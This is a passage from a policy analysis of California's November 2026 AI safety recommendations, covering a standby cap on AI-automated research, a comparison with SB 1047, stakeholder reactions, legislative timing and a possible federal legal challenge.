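The report proposes a standby power to impose a cap once automated research creates a material risk of catastrophe, and states, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Bullock noted a "ban" on recursive self-improvement, but that word is too strong for the proposal.

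AI Special Session, a grassroots campaign, wants the Legislature to go further. It argues on its web page *Newsom* that the technology moves faster than government and that by the time the danger is clear, it may be too late to act. This is a serious objection to any power that relies on officials recognising a danger in time. But an immediate cap would require legislators to decide now how much automation is too much, and they don't yet have the figures on computing power that the report recommends companies disclose.

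The definition could also cause trouble. If Heron writes the code and runs the experiments for its successor while an engineer approves a plan each morning, the work has some human input but perhaps not much human control. A company could avoid a badly drafted cap by keeping that engineer, whereas a limit on computing power would be harder to evade.

### The recommendations and SB 1047

| | SB 1047, as sent to Newsom | Recommendations announced in November 2026 | Change |
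|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut down a model | Developer must build it before training | Developer must demonstrate it | Revived, with outside verification |
| Order to shut down | Attorney general could ask a court | State could order it in an emergency | Goes further |
| Content of safety rules | Developer writes a protocol and must take reasonable care | State sets baseline standards | Goes further |
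| Outside checks | Yearly audit from 2026 | Testing and verification from training to deployment | Goes further |
| Choice of auditor | Developer | State licenses auditors and might assign them | Goes further |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report critical ones within 48 hours | Revived, with a shorter deadline |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers | Extend SB 53's protection to contractors and former employees | Largely revived |
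| AI research by AI | Protocol must address some of the risks | Disclosure of computing power, and a standby power to cap it | Goes further |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | None announced | Missing |
| Duties on data centres | Identify large customers and be able to cut them off | None announced | Missing |
| Official approval before release | No | None announced | Absent from both |

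The missing ban matters less if the state standards turn out to be strict. A standard could forbid releasing any model that gives a novice effective help with a biological weapon, which would be clearer than asking a court whether a risk was unreasonable. If a standard only required developers to test for such help, the company would still decide whether to release the model.

The state's emergency power would not fill this gap, because it is designed for a model that has already gone out of control, while the ban would have covered one that was merely likely to cause a disaster. If Heron's developer announced that it would release a dangerous open-weight model on Friday, an official would need authority to treat the release itself as the emergency, since acting after the release would be too late.

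The recommendations also propose funding CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster, with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors. The California Constitution treats most charges that pay for unrelated services as taxes, so the surcharge would probably need a two-thirds vote in each house.

### The reactions

Most of the published reactions came from supporters, because the governor's office collected and circulated them. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, urged Newsom and the Legislature to act at once. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside auditing of frontier AI, wanted a special session or for the governor to use his existing powers immediately. Jay Shooster of Citizen Safe AI thought Newsom could become "one of the most important people in history" if the proposals became law. Reich, one of the advisers, complained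 that a frontier developer's cafeteria now received more oversight than its models.

Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, was almost as enthusiastic. He said AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety", Newsroom America reports. In 2025, an Assembly committee had made much the same argument for audits.

Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Cuéllar, who had helped lead the 2025 expert report, said the company was encouraged to see the discussion of issues like independent evaluation move forward, without endorsing a state shutdown power. Anthropic had wanted tighter limits in 2024 on enforcement before harm occurred, although its chief executive also suggested private regulators, an idea close to licensed verification organizations.

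Industry groups have raised concerns about the cost of complying and the pace of regulation, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Newsom to Fast-Track AI Safety Rules as California Transition Looms* (2026). They have less reason to campaign loudly before they have a bill to read, and in 2024 the strongest opposition to SB 1047 came months after its introduction.

Wiener now wants similar rules from Congress, where he takes his seat in January. After his election he told MIT Technology Review that he supported a federal AI regulator, mandatory testing and audits, and a kill switch, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). He pointed to legislation proposed by Ro Khanna, one of the eight House Democrats who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047. "We need to slow this down," Wiener said of recursive self-improvement. He was still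 urging strong action on AI in December, according to Lotz's *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress* (2026).

Wiener's opponents have questioned his independence. His campaign benefited from over $3 million from Public First Action, a nonprofit that favours AI regulation and receives substantial funding from Anthropic. He replied that the group backed him because he was the first legislator in the country to introduce and pass AI regulation.

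### A bill and a new governor

As of 5 December 2026, no legislator has introduced a bill to carry out the recommendations. The first opportunity is 7 December, when the new Legislature meets. Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills. He did not name them, but KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026) mentions Senator Josh Becker, whose office had announced legislation in October.

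Newsom could call a special session before he leaves office in January, but he has wavered. "I would love to do it. But I need a partner," he said on 23 November, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). Legislative leaders had not publicly committed to one. A week later, Newsom thought Becerra was more likely to call one.

A special session would save considerable time. In a regular session, the California Constitution normally requires committees to wait 30 days before acting on a new bill, and most laws passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028. A law passed in a special session takes effect on the 91st day after the session ends. In either case, the Legislature needs a two-thirds vote to make a law effective immediately.

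In the meantime, Newsom plans another executive order, which he said he could sign as early as the second week of December. It would let agencies start preparing for the bills before they pass, but it would create no new statutes, and Becerra could withdraw it.

Xavier Becerra has promised quick action on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", the Lost Coast Outpost reports. That pledge covers only part of the package. In *Artificial Intelligence*, his campaign promised firm guardrails against AI that "operates beyond human oversight", written with industry input but not under industry control. He could keep both promises with a bill that left out the cap on automated research and made verification much lighter than the report proposes.

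### The federal challenge

Any new law may also have to survive a lawsuit. President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 told the U.S. attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws. The task force could argue that a law unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce, conflicts with federal rules or is otherwise unlawful. The order cannot cancel a California law by itself, so the task force would have to persuade a court to strike the law down. The order also threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money.

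The shutdown power would be easier for the task force to challenge than SB 53. If California ordered Heron's developer to stop servers in Texas, customers in every state would lose the service, and the task force could argue that one state was governing the whole country's use of AI. California could reply that agents on those servers can attack a hospital in Fresno, and that the Supreme Court let it keep its rules on pork from farms in other states. An order would be easier to defend if it stopped only dangerous activity, ended with the emergency and went quickly before a judge.

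Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, which seems to weaken the argument that federal law already covers the field, but it could still pass one that overrides the states. Wiener opposes broad preemption because he thinks states are useful places to test policy. Newsom, who presented the recommendations in Washington and is widely expected to run for president, asked Congress and Trump to adopt California's framework, or at least to treat it as a minimum that states could build on.
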